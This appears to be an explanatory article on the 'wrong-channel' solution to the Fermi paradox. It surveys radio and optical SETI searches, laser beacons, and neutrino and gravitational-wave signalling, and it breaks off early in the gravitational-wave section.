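# The wrong-channel answer to the Fermi paradox: are aliens signalling by means we do not monitor?

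## What does the wrong-channel answer say?

The wrong-channel answer is a proposed solution to the Fermi paradox in which alien civilizations exist and are sending signals, but we miss the signals because we do not monitor whatever carries them. The paradox is the tension between the reasons to expect many such civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. The physicist and science writer Stephen Webb catalogued the answer in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens ... WHERE IS EVERYBODY?*, which surveyed fifty solutions in 2002 and seventy-five in its second edition of 2015.

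The paradox takes its name from Enrico Fermi, who asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The Galaxy holds a few hundred billion stars, many of them older than the Sun. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of possible traces of alien technology, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) estimate that a craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in a million years. A civilization that never stopped travelling could have made the trip 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Yet nobody has found any alien visitors, relics or messages.

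The wrong-channel answer is meant to explain why we have detected no messages from aliens, which is a separate puzzle from why none have visited. Travel between the stars may be too hard, but that would explain only the lack of visitors. Webb remarks, by comparison, that he has never been to Australia but keeps in touch with events there.

### Why the search began with radio

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, has mostly meant listening with radio telescopes. The argument for doing so goes back to *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, by two Cornell University physicists, Cocconi and Morrison (1959). In *Twenty Years After*, a 1979 memoir, Morrison recalled that their work began when Giuseppe Cocconi asked him whether gamma rays would be the best medium for communication between the stars. Morrison suggested comparing the whole electromagnetic spectrum. Neither man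 knew the rudiments of radio astronomy, and the comparison took them a few weeks of reading.

Cocconi and Morrison imagined a long-lived society near some Sun-like star that had been expecting science to develop here. They reasoned that it would pick a channel (a carrier of information together with a way of using it) that newcomers would discover early and could receive with simple equipment. As far as they knew, only electromagnetic waves could cross the thin ionized gas of the Galaxy without spreading out in direction and arrival time. They suspected that planetary atmospheres absorb most frequencies below about 1 megahertz (MHz, a million cycles per second) and above about 30,000 MHz. Signalling near visible wavelengths or with gamma rays seemed to require enormous power or very complicated techniques. That left radio frequencies from about 1 to 10,000 MHz.

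Noise narrows the choice of frequencies. Webb explains that noise from the Galaxy drowns out weak signals below about 1 gigahertz (GHz, a thousand MHz), and noise from the Earth's atmosphere does so above about 30 GHz. The quietest range is between about 1 and 10 GHz. Hydrogen, the most common element, emits radio waves within that range when neutral, at 1.42 GHz or a wavelength of 21 centimetres. Cocconi and Morrison called this "a unique, objective standard of frequency" that every observer in the universe must know. Later writers extended the window to 1.67 GHz, where the hydroxyl radical (OH) radiates, and named the range between the two frequencies the water hole, since H and OH together make water. In 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake used a telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, to listen to two nearby stars near the hydrogen frequency, but heard nothing from either.

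This reasoning applies only to a sender who wants strangers to notice. It also depends on the equipment of its day. In 1959 nobody had built a laser, and Cocconi and Morrison counted it in radio's favour that existing receivers could already detect such a signal. Twenty years later, Morrison still thought frequencies near the hydrogen line were the best place to look, but he conceded that "even the microwave choice is not sure".

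### Webb's version

Webb lists two versions of the idea. Solution 25 is "They Are Signaling but We Don't Know How to Listen", and Solution 26 is that they are signalling but we don't know which frequency to listen to.

He illustrates Solution 25 with a story from his editor. A radio engineer from 1939 arrives in modern New York, builds a receiver and concludes that the city has almost no useful broadcasts, because he does not know about FM. He is also unaware of lasers, optical fibres and communications satellites. On this argument, if eighty years of progress can leave a competent engineer unaware of the channels in use, we should not expect to recognise those of a culture millions of years ahead of us.

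This persuasive story combines several different failures. The engineer misses FM because he has built the wrong receiver, even though FM is still radio, a carrier he understands. A better receiver would at least show him that something was transmitting, which is all that SETI needs. Vidal and colleagues distinguish receiving a signal from decoding it, and count only receiving as SETI's main task. He would miss the light in an optical fibre because hardly any of it gets out. None of these broadcasters is trying to reach a man with a 1939 receiver, and one who was would transmit in AM.

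That last point is close to Webb's reply. He grants that advanced civilizations could easily talk among themselves in secret. A sender who wants a wide audience has less freedom, because sender and receiver are subject to the same physics and every civilization needs energy to signal. Webb considers electromagnetic waves, particle beams, gravitational waves and tachyons (hypothetical faster-than-light particles, for which there is no evidence), and settles on electromagnetic waves. They take little energy to produce and are easy to receive, and nothing travels faster. They may be the only option for anyone hoping to reach a less developed civilization.

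More recent work has reached much the same verdict. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) concludes that every alternative in the literature is immensely harder to generate or capture than photons, the particles of light and radio. Vidal and colleagues also rank photons as the best carrier, though they say other carriers have advantages in certain situations.

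Solution 26 assumes that the signals are electromagnetic and concerns where in the spectrum to look. A deliberate radio signal would probably occupy a very narrow range of frequencies, because wideband signals are easy to mistake for background noise. The narrowest natural sources, clouds that amplify microwaves much as a laser amplifies light, have signals about 300 hertz wide. Free electrons between the stars smear out anything narrower than about 0.1 hertz. Dividing the range from 1 MHz to 300 GHz into slots of 0.1 hertz would give three trillion slots to check, ninety billion of them in the quiet band. The pioneers therefore tried hard to guess a special frequency. The guess matters less today because modern spectrometers cover billions of channels at once.

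Webb does not believe that a missed channel resolves the paradox. He favours Solution 75, which is that no other beings exist who build civilizations and with whom we could communicate. Like his biologist friends, he thinks life may start often but sees nothing inevitable in the steps from simple cells to complex organisms, high intelligence, language and science.

### A poor search or an unknown carrier

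People who say that we are listening on the wrong channel can mean two rather different things.

The modest claim is that the signals use a carrier we understand and can detect, but have searched poorly. Laser light is the leading example, though much of the radio spectrum would qualify too. The limits of past searches support this claim. Jason Wright and colleagues argued in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) that earlier failed searches excluded only current transmissions of certain kinds and powers, from certain places, by transmitters switched on for enough of the time. They considered this very weak evidence against civilizations that communicate by electromagnetic waves. Astronomers can also test the modest claim by building the missing instrument and looking.

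The bolder claim is that the signals use something we cannot yet receive. Carl Sagan made an early version of this claim in *On the Detectivity of Advanced Galactic Civilizations* (1973). He argued that societies far enough ahead of us will have technologies and know laws of nature that are inaccessible to us, and will probably have little interest in talking to us. If this "communication horizon" lies about a thousand years in our future, only about one technical civilization in 10,000 is within our reach, and the nearest of those is some 10,000 light years away. That fraction assumes that civilizations last ten million years on average and spend a thousand of those years on our side of the horizon, and both numbers are guesses. Sagan still thought radio searches could succeed, though they might require much larger telescopes or attention to the nearer galaxies.

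The physics survey *A Mini Review of some Dark Matter/BSM Physics and a Bit More* (2025) goes even further, suggesting that advanced civilizations may communicate through physics beyond the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces. No one can rule this out, but no one can estimate what resources it would take or design a search for it, so it remains only a possibility. Signalling by neutrinos or gravitational waves is an intermediate case, because physicists can detect both, though only with great effort.

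### How signals weaken with distance

Much of the argument about channels turns on two pieces of physics. The first is the inverse-square law. A transmitter of power P that radiates equally in all directions spreads its energy over a sphere, so at distance d each square metre receives

P / (4πd²).

A signal is a hundred times weaker at ten times the distance. Vidal and colleagues describe this as the main obstacle to interstellar communication and mention relays as one remedy. One repeater halfway halves the total power needed, and nine evenly spaced repeaters cut it to a tenth, but someone has to put them in place first.

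The other remedy is to send the energy in one direction. Every beam spreads, though, and even a laser beam is a very slender cone. Light or radio waves of wavelength λ leaving a mirror or dish of diameter D spread through an angle of about 1.22 λ/D radians. (Strictly, this is the angle from the centre of the beam to the first dark ring around it, but it is also roughly the width of the bright core.) Multiplying this angle by the distance travelled gives the beam's width on arrival.

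Take infrared light with a wavelength of 1 micrometre, a 10-metre mirror, and a distance of 1 parsec (pc), which is 3.26 light years or 3.09 × 10¹³ km. The nearest star is a little further away, at 1.3 pc. The angle is 1.22 × 10⁻⁶ / 10, or 1.22 × 10⁻⁷ radians, and the width at 1 pc is

1.22 × 10⁻⁷ × 3.09 × 10¹³ km ≈ 3.8 million km.

The beam's width is about ten times the distance from the Earth to the Moon, or a fortieth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Within the beam, the light is roughly 10¹⁵ times stronger than it would be if the same power went out in all directions. The Earth moves along its orbit at 30 km a second and would cross a stationary beam of that width in about a day and a half, so the sender has to know where the planet will be when the light arrives.

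Radio beams are much wider. A 100-metre dish transmitting at the hydrogen line produces a beam about 79 billion km across at 1 pc, which is several times the width of Neptune's orbit. Such a beam is easy to aim, but it concentrates the power by a factor of only about two million.

### Beacons, directed links and leakage

How plausible the wrong-channel answer looks depends on what sort of signal we are supposed to be missing.

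The wrong-channel answer is weakest for beacons, which are signals meant for strangers to notice, because a sender who wants newcomers to notice has good reason to use a channel they can receive. Beacons are also the easiest signals to find. In *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021), Wright argued that early searches concentrated on beacons largely because they were practically the only signals the equipment could detect, not because searchers believed beacons must exist. He added that a radio search for beacons can also pick up transmissions meant for someone else.

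A directed link is a narrow beam between two parties who know of each other and can use any carrier that suits them both. We would probably miss their conversation, but the carrier might have little to do with it. The infrared beam in the example above covers about one part in 10¹⁵ of the sender's sky. The radio beam covers about one part in two and a half million, so an outsider in a random direction would almost certainly miss it too. Vidal and colleagues also point out that well-encrypted or highly compressed messages resemble noise. Narrow beams and coding could therefore explain why we haven't detected directed links, even if everyone used radio.

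Leakage is radiation that escapes from a civilization's own activities without being meant for anyone else. Earth has leaked television and military radar signals for decades. According to *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022), our present technology could detect leakage of that strength from a few tens of light years away, and a civilization that moved its traffic into optical fibres would stop leaking it. A change of channel could therefore hide such a civilization, but beyond that distance we could not have detected its leakage anyway. The usual searches are also poorly suited to finding leakage. *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (2026) argues that societies that are not trying to signal others would show up as a whole planet's faint transmissions spread across many frequencies, whereas most searches have looked for a single sharp spike.

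### What a defender of the answer has to show

A defender of the wrong-channel answer has to name a channel that would be attractive for the purpose, not just point out that others exist. They have to consider the resources needed for both the transmitter and the receiver, and whether the channel suits first contact, since one that is excellent for civilizations already in touch may be useless for reaching strangers.

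The wrong-channel answer requires nearly every civilization to avoid the channels we monitor. If there are many civilizations, a single nearby one with a strong radio beacon would end the silence. Webb is wary of any solution that depends on such uniformity. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 258*, he finds it hard to believe that every civilization would behave the same way, especially since small groups or even individuals in a very advanced society might have enough power to make themselves visible.

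Finally, the use of the channel has to account for what we fail to see. The signals must be of a kind that our existing instruments would have missed. Sending messages by neutrino would not hide the sender's probes or the waste heat of its industry, so the absence of both would still need a separate explanation.

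## Could the signals be laser light, and how well have we looked?

Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, and a year later Robert Schwartz and Charles Townes proposed that other civilizations might use lasers to signal between the stars. Their idea came only two years after Cocconi and Morrison's, but optical SETI, the search for artificial light, took decades to get under way. The earliest pulse searches that *Interstellar communication. X. The colors of optical SETI* (2018) cites were published in 1993.

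Part of the reason is that SETI had already settled on radio. Howard, Horowitz and colleagues (2004), in *Search for Nanosecond Optical Pulses from Nearby Solar-Type Stars*, also point to a technical mistake. People who compared the two channels sometimes assumed that an optical receiver, like a radio receiver, must mix the incoming wave with a reference wave. Mixing adds noise, which hardly matters in radio, where photons are plentiful, but is serious for a faint optical signal. A detector that counts photons avoids the problem. Townes compared the channels again in 1983 and found light about as good as radio for a given transmitter power, or slightly better. Lasers have also improved. Howard and colleagues estimate that their power had doubled roughly every year for thirty years.

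### How a laser can outshine a star

A laser on or near a planet has to stand out against the planet's star, because from far away the two look like a single point of light. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, far more than any laser we can imagine building. But a laser can concentrate its energy into a narrow beam and short pulses.

Take a pulse of 1 megajoule, about what an electric kettle uses in eight minutes, and release it in one nanosecond (a billionth of a second). The power during the pulse is

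10⁶ J / 10⁻⁹ s = 10¹⁵ W.

As in the earlier example, a 10-metre mirror concentrates infrared light by a further factor of about 10¹⁵. To a receiver in the beam, the laser looks as bright as a source emitting 10³⁰ watts in all directions, about 2,600 times the Sun's output. This ratio is the same at any distance, because the laser light and the starlight weaken at the same rate.

The advantage lasts only as long as the pulse. If the laser fires once a second, its average apparent brightness is nearly 400,000 times less than the Sun's, so an ordinary long exposure would show nothing unusual.

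Howard and colleagues made a similar calculation for a laser that the Lawrence Livermore laboratory had designed for fusion research, which would produce 4.7-megajoule pulses lasting 3 nanoseconds. Sent between two 10-metre telescopes 1,000 light years apart, each pulse would deliver about 1,500 photons, while a Sun-like star would deliver about 0.1 in the same time. The ratio, roughly 10,000, is higher than the earlier 2,600 because their pulse is more powerful and they counted only the star's visible light.

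### Looking for flashes

Starlight reaches a telescope as single photons at irregular intervals. A 1-metre telescope pointed at a Sun-like star 1,000 light years away collects only about 300,000 photons a second, so several rarely arrive within the same nanosecond. To search for laser pulses, astronomers split the light between two fast detectors and look for bursts of photons that both register at once. At typical rates, starlight alone would cause a false detection about once in 2,800 hours.

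From 1998 to 2003, Howard and colleagues ran such a detector on a 1.5-metre telescope in Harvard, Massachusetts, using light that another instrument did not need. They observed 6,176 stars for 2,378 hours and could detect 100 photons per square metre arriving within 5 nanoseconds. Most of their 1,117 candidate events came from electrical discharges inside the detectors in humid weather. After they removed the bad nights, 274 events remained, scattered among 4,730 stars much as random noise would be.

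With one telescope, the team could not tell a single real flash from noise, so it added a twin at Princeton in 2001. The two telescopes watched 1,142 objects together for 244 hours and produced one possible match, from the star HIP 107395 on 17 September 2003. The recorded times were a millisecond apart, but Princeton's precise clock was out of order, and the computer clocks could be wrong by 50 milliseconds. Both signals also looked like electrical discharges, and another 140 minutes of joint observation found no repeat. Howard and colleagues attributed the match to noise.

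Howard and colleagues observed thousands of stars, but each star in the cleaned data got only about 22 minutes on average. They imagined a sender using one laser to signal a million stars in turn, so that each star received a flash about every three hours. A 22-minute observation would miss that flash seven times out of eight. They also could not have detected the fusion laser in their own example at 1,000 light years, because it would deliver only about 19 photons per square metre, at an infrared wavelength their detectors could not register. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) lists another pulse search, of 10,000 stars and 100 galaxies, with only slightly better sensitivity.

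Larger mirrors can detect much fainter flashes. VERITAS, a group of four 12-metre telescopes in Arizona, normally records the nanosecond flashes that cosmic rays and gamma rays cause in the Earth's atmosphere. *A VERITAS/Breakthrough Listen Search for Optical Technosignatures* (Acharyya, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for lasers with these telescopes, in partnership with Breakthrough Listen, a large SETI programme. A distant laser should appear as the same sharp point in all four telescopes, whereas a flash in the atmosphere looks smeared and shifts position from one telescope to the next. The team examined 140 hours of data on 272 targets. Automatic tests eliminated all but four of the 162 million recorded events, and the team rejected those four on inspection.

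Their typical sensitivity was about 3 photons per square metre, about thirty times better than Harvard's. They tested the method on a laser aboard the CALIPSO satellite and detected its pulses at about 10 photons per square metre. But only a fifth of the pulses in that faint pass triggered the telescopes, because the electronics are designed for a spread-out flash and can miss a sharp point.

Acharyya and colleagues also argue that blue and ultraviolet pulses are a natural choice for a beacon. They reason that any technological civilization would probably study cosmic rays and might build telescopes like these to do it. A sender could then expect newcomers to have a suitable receiver before they thought of looking for messages. This is much like the argument for the hydrogen line, and both depend on other civilizations developing as ours did.

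In 2025 Richard Stanton reported a stranger result, unexplained pulses in starlight. In 2023 the Sun-like star HD 89389, about 100 light years away, brightened, dimmed and brightened again within a fraction of a second. It did almost exactly the same about four seconds later. Stanton then found a similar pair of pulses, which he had first put down to birds, in his 2019 observations of the star 51 Pegasi.

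These pulses do not look like laser flashes, because the starlight dimmed. A whole star cannot dim that fast, since light takes more than two seconds to travel the Sun's radius, so the cause was probably somewhere between the star and the detector, or in the detector itself. It could have been a disturbance in the atmosphere or a small object passing in front of the star. One telescope cannot show how far away the cause was, but several spaced apart could help to distinguish these possibilities. The pulses remain unexplained and are weak evidence for a signal.

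### Looking for narrow lines

The other method looks for light concentrated at a single wavelength instead of short pulses. A spectrograph splits starlight into thousands of narrow wavelength bands. Nearly all of a laser's light would fall in one band, so it would only have to stand out against the starlight in that band. This method can detect a continuous beam, and it can use spectra that astronomers have already taken to look for planets.

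Tellis and Marcy (2017), in *A Search for Laser Emission with Megawatt Thresholds from 5600 FGKM Stars*, examined 67,708 spectra from the 10-metre Keck telescope in Hawaii. They added artificial laser lines to the data to see which ones their program would find. Assuming that the sender also used a 10-metre mirror, the weakest laser they could detect ranged from 3 kilowatts to 13 megawatts, depending on the star and the wavelength. The threshold was lowest for M dwarfs, which are faint red stars. Twelve candidates passed the first checks, but they rejected them all after a closer look.

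They estimate that their 5,600 stars have about 2,000 warm, Earth-sized planets, and conclude that fewer than 0.1% of such planets are beaming detectable lasers at us. This limit covers only lasers aimed at us. Ivanov (2025) notes in *Optical SETI at ESO in the 2040s* that laser beams are so narrow that the senders must at least have put the Solar System on their list of targets.

Zuckerman, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life*, used the Automated Planet Finder, a 2.4-metre telescope in California, to search 388 stars. They required a spectral line to appear in three exposures in a row, which removes most cosmic-ray hits on the camera. They also subtracted a model of each star's normal spectrum. They could have detected an 84-kilowatt laser at the sample's median distance of 78.5 light years, but found no convincing candidate.

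One search for laser lines, Fields and Goodman's *A 2821 Star Optical SETI Survey using ESO HARPS archival data* (2025), left three narrow spikes unexplained. It started with 285 spikes in spectra from a planet-hunting instrument in Chile. Cosmic rays, stray light from a calibration lamp and natural emission explained most of them. Four of the last seven appeared at the same wavelength in other stars observed on the same night, so their source must be on or near the Earth. None of the remaining three has repeated. Two come from M dwarfs and one from a pulsating red giant, so Fields and Goodman still have to rule out natural activity in the stars.

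### Watching the whole sky

Star-by-star searches cover very little of the sky, and they can miss a rare flash even from a star on their list. The Harvard group therefore built a 1.8-metre telescope that let the sky drift past its detectors. According to Acharyya and colleagues, it observed for 7,320 hours between 2007 and 2012 and covered the northern sky four times. But it observed each point for as little as 48 seconds per pass, so it would usually have missed a flash that came every few hours too.

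Two newer projects aim to watch wide areas of sky for much longer. PANOSETI (Panoramic SETI) plans to cover the whole observable sky with many cheap telescopes. Lick Observatory's *Innovative Telescopes Set to Detect New Phenomena, Signals from Deep Space* describes the installation of the first two in California.

LaserSETI, a project of the SETI Institute, uses simpler equipment. Gough (2026), in *Saudi Arabia Joins the Search for Alien Civilizations*, explains that each camera has a commercial lens with a view about 75 degrees across. A grating behind the lens spreads starlight into a band of colours but doesn't spread laser light, which has a single wavelength. The SETI Institute (2024) said the network covered 18.5% of the sky from California and Hawaii, and 31.4% with a new site in Arizona. A site in Puerto Rico followed.

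In October 2026 the institute announced two stations at AlUla in Saudi Arabia, LaserSETI's fifth site and its first in Asia. *Lighthouse Looking* (David, 2026) reports that engineers installed them on 19 August and that they are now collecting data. Comparing sites should help rule out local flashes. But camera lenses gather very little light, so a pulse must be much brighter for the network to detect it than for a large telescope to do so.

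### Would a cheap beacon flash more slowly?

Most pulse searches look for nanosecond flashes because they most easily outshine a star. Apai, Lin and Wagner (2026), in *The Interstellar Laser Beacons Hypothesis and the Cosmic Lighthouses Project*, argue that a sender on a budget would choose pulses lasting microseconds or milliseconds. A beacon might have to run unattended for centuries, which favours simple, sturdy, mass-produced parts. On Earth, a laser diode that produces microsecond pulses can cost about $100, while a typical nanosecond system costs about $10,000 and a femtosecond system, with pulses a million times shorter still, costs more than $100,000.

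Slower pulses are too weak to outshine a star, so Apai and colleagues suggest placing the beacon well away from one. The distance needed is modest. Seen from Alpha Centauri, the Voyager spacecraft are already about 2 arcminutes from the Sun, a gap that a small amateur telescope could resolve.

Most existing searches would miss such a beacon. Targeted searches point at stars, while ordinary sky surveys take exposures of seconds or longer and would record the beacon, if at all, as a faint steady object. Apai and colleagues propose an all-sky survey with 1-metre telescopes taking an image every 10 microseconds. Their test case is a beacon with a peak power of 100 megawatts and a 1-metre transmitting mirror, sending 413 pulses a second, each 10 microseconds long. By their figures, a telescope 20 pc away would detect about one photon for every 800 pulses. The survey would have to work out the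 timing of the pulses and add up 100 million of them over a week to detect the beacon out to 20–22 pc. About 3,000 stars lie within 20 pc.

The argument about current blind spots is sound for beacons far from stars but weaker for beacons close to them. Tellis and Marcy point out that a spectrograph adds up all the light in an exposure, so a train of pulses shows up as a spectral line however long each pulse lasts. They could have detected pulses arriving once a second with only about one photon per square metre in each. They would still have missed this beacon, because its infrared wavelength of 1.064 micrometres is outside their range.

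At least one search has also checked empty sky for slower flashes. *Laser Communication with Proxima and Alpha Centauri using the Solar Gravitational Lens* (2021) reports a search for sub-second pulses from places where a probe could use the Sun's gravity to focus messages to or from those stars. The larger of two telescopes recorded 77 candidates, but none appeared in the smaller one. Particles striking the camera probably caused them.

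PANOSETI could also help, though Apai and colleagues know of no full-scale deployment. The camera they describe has 32 × 32 pixels covering 100 square degrees, or about a third of a degree per pixel, which is much finer than the resolution of about 10 degrees they object to. PANOSETI's pixels are still more than 200 times coarser than the ones they propose, so each would collect far more background light.

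The economic argument is harder to assess. Tomaswick (2026), in *Are We Missing Alien Lighthouses?*, notes that some SETI researchers doubt whether our idea of cost would mean anything to aliens. Even if it does, the test beacon's light would cover a circle only about 12 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun after travelling 20 pc, so the sender would have to aim at each star separately. A single beacon that spent a week on each of 3,000 stars would return to us only once in 58 years, and the proposed survey would watch each part of the sky for about a week in a decade. The survey would probably succeed only if there were many beacons or if one stayed pointed at us for years.

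### Dust, infrared light and shorter wavelengths

Even a perfect visible-light search could not cover the whole Galaxy. Gas and dust absorb and scatter light on its way between the stars, a loss that astronomers call extinction. Howard and colleagues use an average for light of 1 micrometre that amounts to a surviving fraction of

10^(−d/5,000),

where d is the distance in parsecs. About 87% of the light survives a journey of 1,000 light years, 40% survives 2,000 pc, and only 1% survives 10,000 pc. Shorter visible wavelengths fare worse. Tens of millions of Sun-like stars still lie within the few thousand parsecs that visible light can usefully cross, but most of the Galaxy is beyond that range.

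Longer infrared waves pass through dust much more easily, so a sender with distant targets has good reason to use them. Infrared searches are few, partly because efficient nanosecond detectors for infrared light arrived only recently (*Interstellar communication. XI. Short pulse duration limits of optical SETI*, 2018). A 1-metre telescope at Lick Observatory has surveyed 1,280 objects for pulses between 0.95 and 1.65 micrometres without finding a signal. Howard and colleagues suggest wavelengths of 2 to 10 micrometres for crossing long distances in the Galaxy's disc, but neither that survey nor PANOSETI covers this range.

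X-rays appeal because a mirror could in principle focus them into a beam a thousand times narrower than a mirror of the same size could form with near-infrared light, since a wavelength of 1 nanometre is a thousand times shorter. Michael Hippke and Duncan Forgan searched archived X-ray spectra for narrow artificial lines and found 19 candidates, which they judged to be natural. Gamma rays, which Cocconi first asked about, have had even less attention as a way to send messages. A typical gamma-ray photon carries about a million times the energy of a near-infrared one, so the same energy produces far fewer photons. Earth's atmosphere blocks both X-rays and gamma rays, so they might suit a directed link between civilizations with telescopes in space, but they are a poor choice for a beacon meant for newcomers.

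Astronomers therefore do monitor light now, but the coverage is patchy. If a civilization around one of the Keck stars had continuously aimed a visible laser of about ten megawatts at us through a 10-metre mirror, Tellis and Marcy would very probably have found it. They could easily have missed a sender who flashed us every few hours, used longer infrared wavelengths or placed a beacon in empty space. The modest form of the wrong-channel answer remains possible for light, and astronomers can test much more of it with telescopes they already know how to build.

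## Could they be sending neutrinos, gravitational waves or objects?

The less familiar channels we might be missing use carriers other than photons. Hippke (2017), in *Benchmarking information carriers*, compared them by how much information each could deliver per joule of energy. He assumed that a sender has limited energy and prefers more information, earlier arrival and simpler machinery. These assumptions suit a directed link better than a beacon. For a beacon that sends only a few bits in all directions, Hippke thought we know too little to pick the best carrier.

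Most particles are poor candidates for carrying signals between stars. Interstellar magnetic fields deflect charged particles such as electrons and protons, so they lose their original direction. Neutrons have no charge, but they soon decay. Even at an energy of 10¹⁴ electronvolts (eV), where relativity greatly extends its life, a neutron typically lasts only about 2.8 years. That leaves neutrinos, gravitational waves and solid objects.

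Hippke measured them against light. For two equal mirrors of diameter D metres, a distance of d parsecs and a wavelength of λ nanometres, his formula is

bits per joule ≈ D⁴ / (λ d²).

The diameter matters so much because a larger sending mirror narrows the beam and a larger receiving mirror catches more of it. With 10-metre mirrors, infrared light of 1 micrometre (1,000 nanometres) and a distance of 1 pc, the result is about 10 bits per joule. A joule produces about 5 × 10¹⁸ photons of this light, but only about ten reach the receiving mirror, and Hippke counts one bit per photon received.

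### Sending a word through rock

Neutrinos are almost massless particles that pass through nearly everything, so dust would not dim a signal. At high energies, very few arrive naturally from any one direction, so a signal would stand out. But nearly all the neutrinos would also pass through a detector without being recorded, which makes a signal hard to receive.

Physicists have already used neutrinos to send a message. Stancil, Adamson and colleagues (2012) report in *Demonstration of Communication using Neutrinos* that they sent the word "neutrino" through 240 metres of rock at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago. An accelerator fired protons at a carbon target, producing particles that decayed into neutrinos. A 170-ton detector about a kilometre away recorded the few that interacted in it. A pulse stood for 1 and no pulse for 0.

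Each pulse began with more than 20 trillion protons, yet the detector registered an average of only 0.81 events per pulse. At that average, it would register nothing for 44% of the pulses (e^(−0.81)). Since about half the bits were 1s, roughly 22% of all bits were wrong on a single pass. The team repeated the message and added an error-correcting code, which reduced the error rate to 1% but slowed transmission to about 0.1 bits per second.

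This kind of link is impractical over interstellar distances. Hallsjö (2026), in *Direct Neutrino Communication Through the Earth*, calculated the power needed to send one bit per second over 5,000 km to a 10,000-ton detector. Under generous assumptions, the neutrinos alone would have to carry 24.4 megawatts during each "on" pulse. This power grows with the square of the distance, so the same link over 1 pc would need about 9 × 10²⁶ watts, more than twice the Sun's output.

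### Neutrinos at 6.3 PeV

More energetic neutrinos form a narrower beam and are more likely to interact. Learned, Pakvasa and Zee (2008), in *Galactic Neutrino Communication*, proposed using electron antineutrinos at one particular energy. When such a particle meets an electron with just enough energy to create a W boson, a heavy particle involved in radioactive decay, the chance of a reaction rises sharply. Physicists call this the Glashow resonance. In units where the speed of light is 1, the energy is

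m_W² / (2m_e) = (80.4 GeV)² / (2 × 0.000511 GeV) ≈ 6.3 million GeV,

or 6.3 PeV (1 GeV is a billion electronvolts and 1 PeV is a million GeV). At this energy, according to *Neutrinos and their interactions with matter* (2022), the reaction is more than 300 times as likely as an ordinary neutrino collision with a proton or neutron. The antineutrinos travel about 100 km through water on average, so a detector 1 km deep would catch about 1% of them.

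Learned and colleagues would encode the message in the timing of the pulses. If the gaps average 2,200 seconds and the receiver can time them to about two microseconds, each gap can have a billion different lengths, so it carries 30 bits. Sending everything three times would still deliver 143,000 bits a year.

Learned and colleagues described two transmitters designed to reach a target 1,000 pc away. One would collide electrons and positrons, and would need roughly the Sun's entire power output to send one pulse a second. The other would accelerate short-lived particles called pions to 30 PeV and let them decay, producing a much tighter neutrino beam. They estimated that each pulse from this second design would take about a gigajoule, so sending one a second would require about the output of a large power station.

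That estimate looks much too low. For the first transmitter, they wanted 100 neutrinos to cross each square kilometre at the far end, so that a cubic-kilometre detector would catch one. They gave the pion beam a width of 10 million km, and covering a circle that wide at that density takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ neutrinos. Each carries about a thousandth of a joule, so the pulse needs 8 × 10¹² joules before any losses, or 8,000 times their figure. The beam angle they quote would make the circle nearly thirty times wider, which would raise the energy by a further factor of several hundred. An advanced civilization might still be able to supply that energy, but it would need more than the output of one power station.

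By Hippke's formula, neutrinos also deliver far fewer bits per joule than light. At a distance of 1 pc, PeV neutrinos sent to a 100-cubic-kilometre detector would deliver about one bit for every ten billion joules. Infrared light sent between 10-metre mirrors would deliver about 100 billion times as many bits per joule.

The two beams in this comparison are about equally wide, but each PeV neutrino takes nearly 10¹⁵ times the energy of an infrared photon. The neutrino detector is much larger than the mirror, which makes up some of the difference, but most of the neutrinos go straight through it. Focusing neutrinos also takes more energy. A 1-metre mirror can form a beam this narrow with ultraviolet photons of only 15 eV, while by Hippke's beam formula an accelerator needs particles of about 10¹⁵ eV, or 7 × 10¹³ times as much energy each.

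Dust dims light too little to close the gap. At the average extinction given earlier, it dims 1-micrometre light by a factor of only about 40 over 8,000 pc, roughly the distance to the Galactic centre.

### Stars as amplifiers

Another proposal would use stars to boost a neutrino signal. Learned and others suggested aiming neutrinos at Cepheids, bright stars that swell and shrink with a regular period. The neutrinos would deposit energy inside the star and shift the timing of its pulses, spelling out a message like Morse code. Anyone watching the star would receive the message as ordinary light, without needing a neutrino detector. In 2015 Hippke and co-workers looked for such a signal in the pulsating star KIC 5520878 and concluded that its odd timing was probably natural.

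Jackson (2019), in *A Neutrino Beacon*, imagined 10¹⁸ small accelerators orbiting a neutron star, whose gravity would focus their neutrinos into fine beams. The whole beacon would use about a hundredth of the Sun's power. Jackson put the chance of a beam hitting a detector 10,000 light years away at about one in a thousand, but he mistakenly compared angles instead of areas. At that distance each beam would be about 4 cm across, and all 10¹⁸ together would cover about one part in 10²⁶ of the sky, so the beacon would almost never reach anyone.

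### What IceCube would see

IceCube, a detector at the South Pole, monitors a cubic kilometre of ice for flashes from neutrino collisions. Learned and colleagues expected a sender to aim for this kind of instrument. In over a decade, IceCube has recorded only a few neutrinos with PeV energies, according to *Excitation of the Glashow resonance without neutrino beams* (2025). One of them left about 6.05 PeV in the ice, and *Detection of a particle shower at the Glashow resonance with IceCube* (2021) identifies it as a likely case of the Glashow resonance. The statistical significance is only 2.3 sigma, according to *Lepton interactions from GeV to EeV* (2026), well short of the five sigma that particle physicists usually require for a discovery.

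Learned and colleagues argued that a few events at 6.3 PeV would reveal an artificial source, because nothing natural emits neutrinos at only that energy. But natural neutrinos come in a wide range of energies, and the Glashow resonance makes a detector especially sensitive to those near 6.3 PeV. Detectors should therefore record some natural events near that energy, so a single event there is not evidence of a sender.

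Their other test is better because two or more such neutrinos from precisely the same direction, with no burst of other radiation, would be very hard to explain naturally. But IceCube can fix the direction of this kind of event only to within several degrees, so a convincing case might take more than two. Learned and colleagues thought physicists would notice such a pattern in their normal work, without a special search.

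### Why gravitational waves need huge masses

Accelerating masses produce gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. Matter hardly affects these waves, so they cross the Galaxy almost unchanged. A passing wave stretches and squeezes a detector, and physicists measure the wave's strength as strain, the fractional change in the detector's length. LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States, can measure strains of about 10⁻²².

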